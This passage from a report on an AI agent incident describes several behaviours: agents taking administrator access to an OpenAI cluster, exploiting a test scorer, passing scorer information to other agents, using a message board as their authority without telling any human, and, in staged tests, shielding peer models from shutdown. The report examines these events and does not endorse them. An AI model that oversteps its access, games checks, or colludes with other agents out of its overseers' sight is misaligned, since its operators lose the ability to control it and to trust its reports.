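Later in the incident, between July 13 and July 19, agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster that supported virtual machines used in the company's research. Control over such machines would be useful to an agent that wanted to keep running. OpenAI attributes all of the agents' actions to their attempts to solve the tests, but METR's investigation did not cover this period, so no independent account of the agents' aims during it is available.

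The lack of a survival motive doesn't make the incident less serious. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and so does one of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

### Helping other agents

Some of the behavior can't be explained by agents caring only about their own tasks or about their own survival. Agents gave away discoveries that didn't help them, and some set up programs to send information about the scorer to other agents after their own runs had ended. One described this in its reasoning as altruistic. An agent that cared only about its own task had no reason to risk failing it to help agents with different tasks, and an agent that cared about its own survival had even less reason. The models that protected other models from shutdown in staged tests showed a similar concern for their peers.

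A few agents refused to take part in the attack because they considered it unethical, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from the hacked server. But hardly any agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Several seemed to treat the message board as the authority they should report to.

OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication began because it had trained models to work in teams, and they kept doing so when they were supposed to work alone. It is now training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. Without that distrust, a group of agents can be hard to stop even if none of them tries to avoid being shut down, because each one passes its work to the next.
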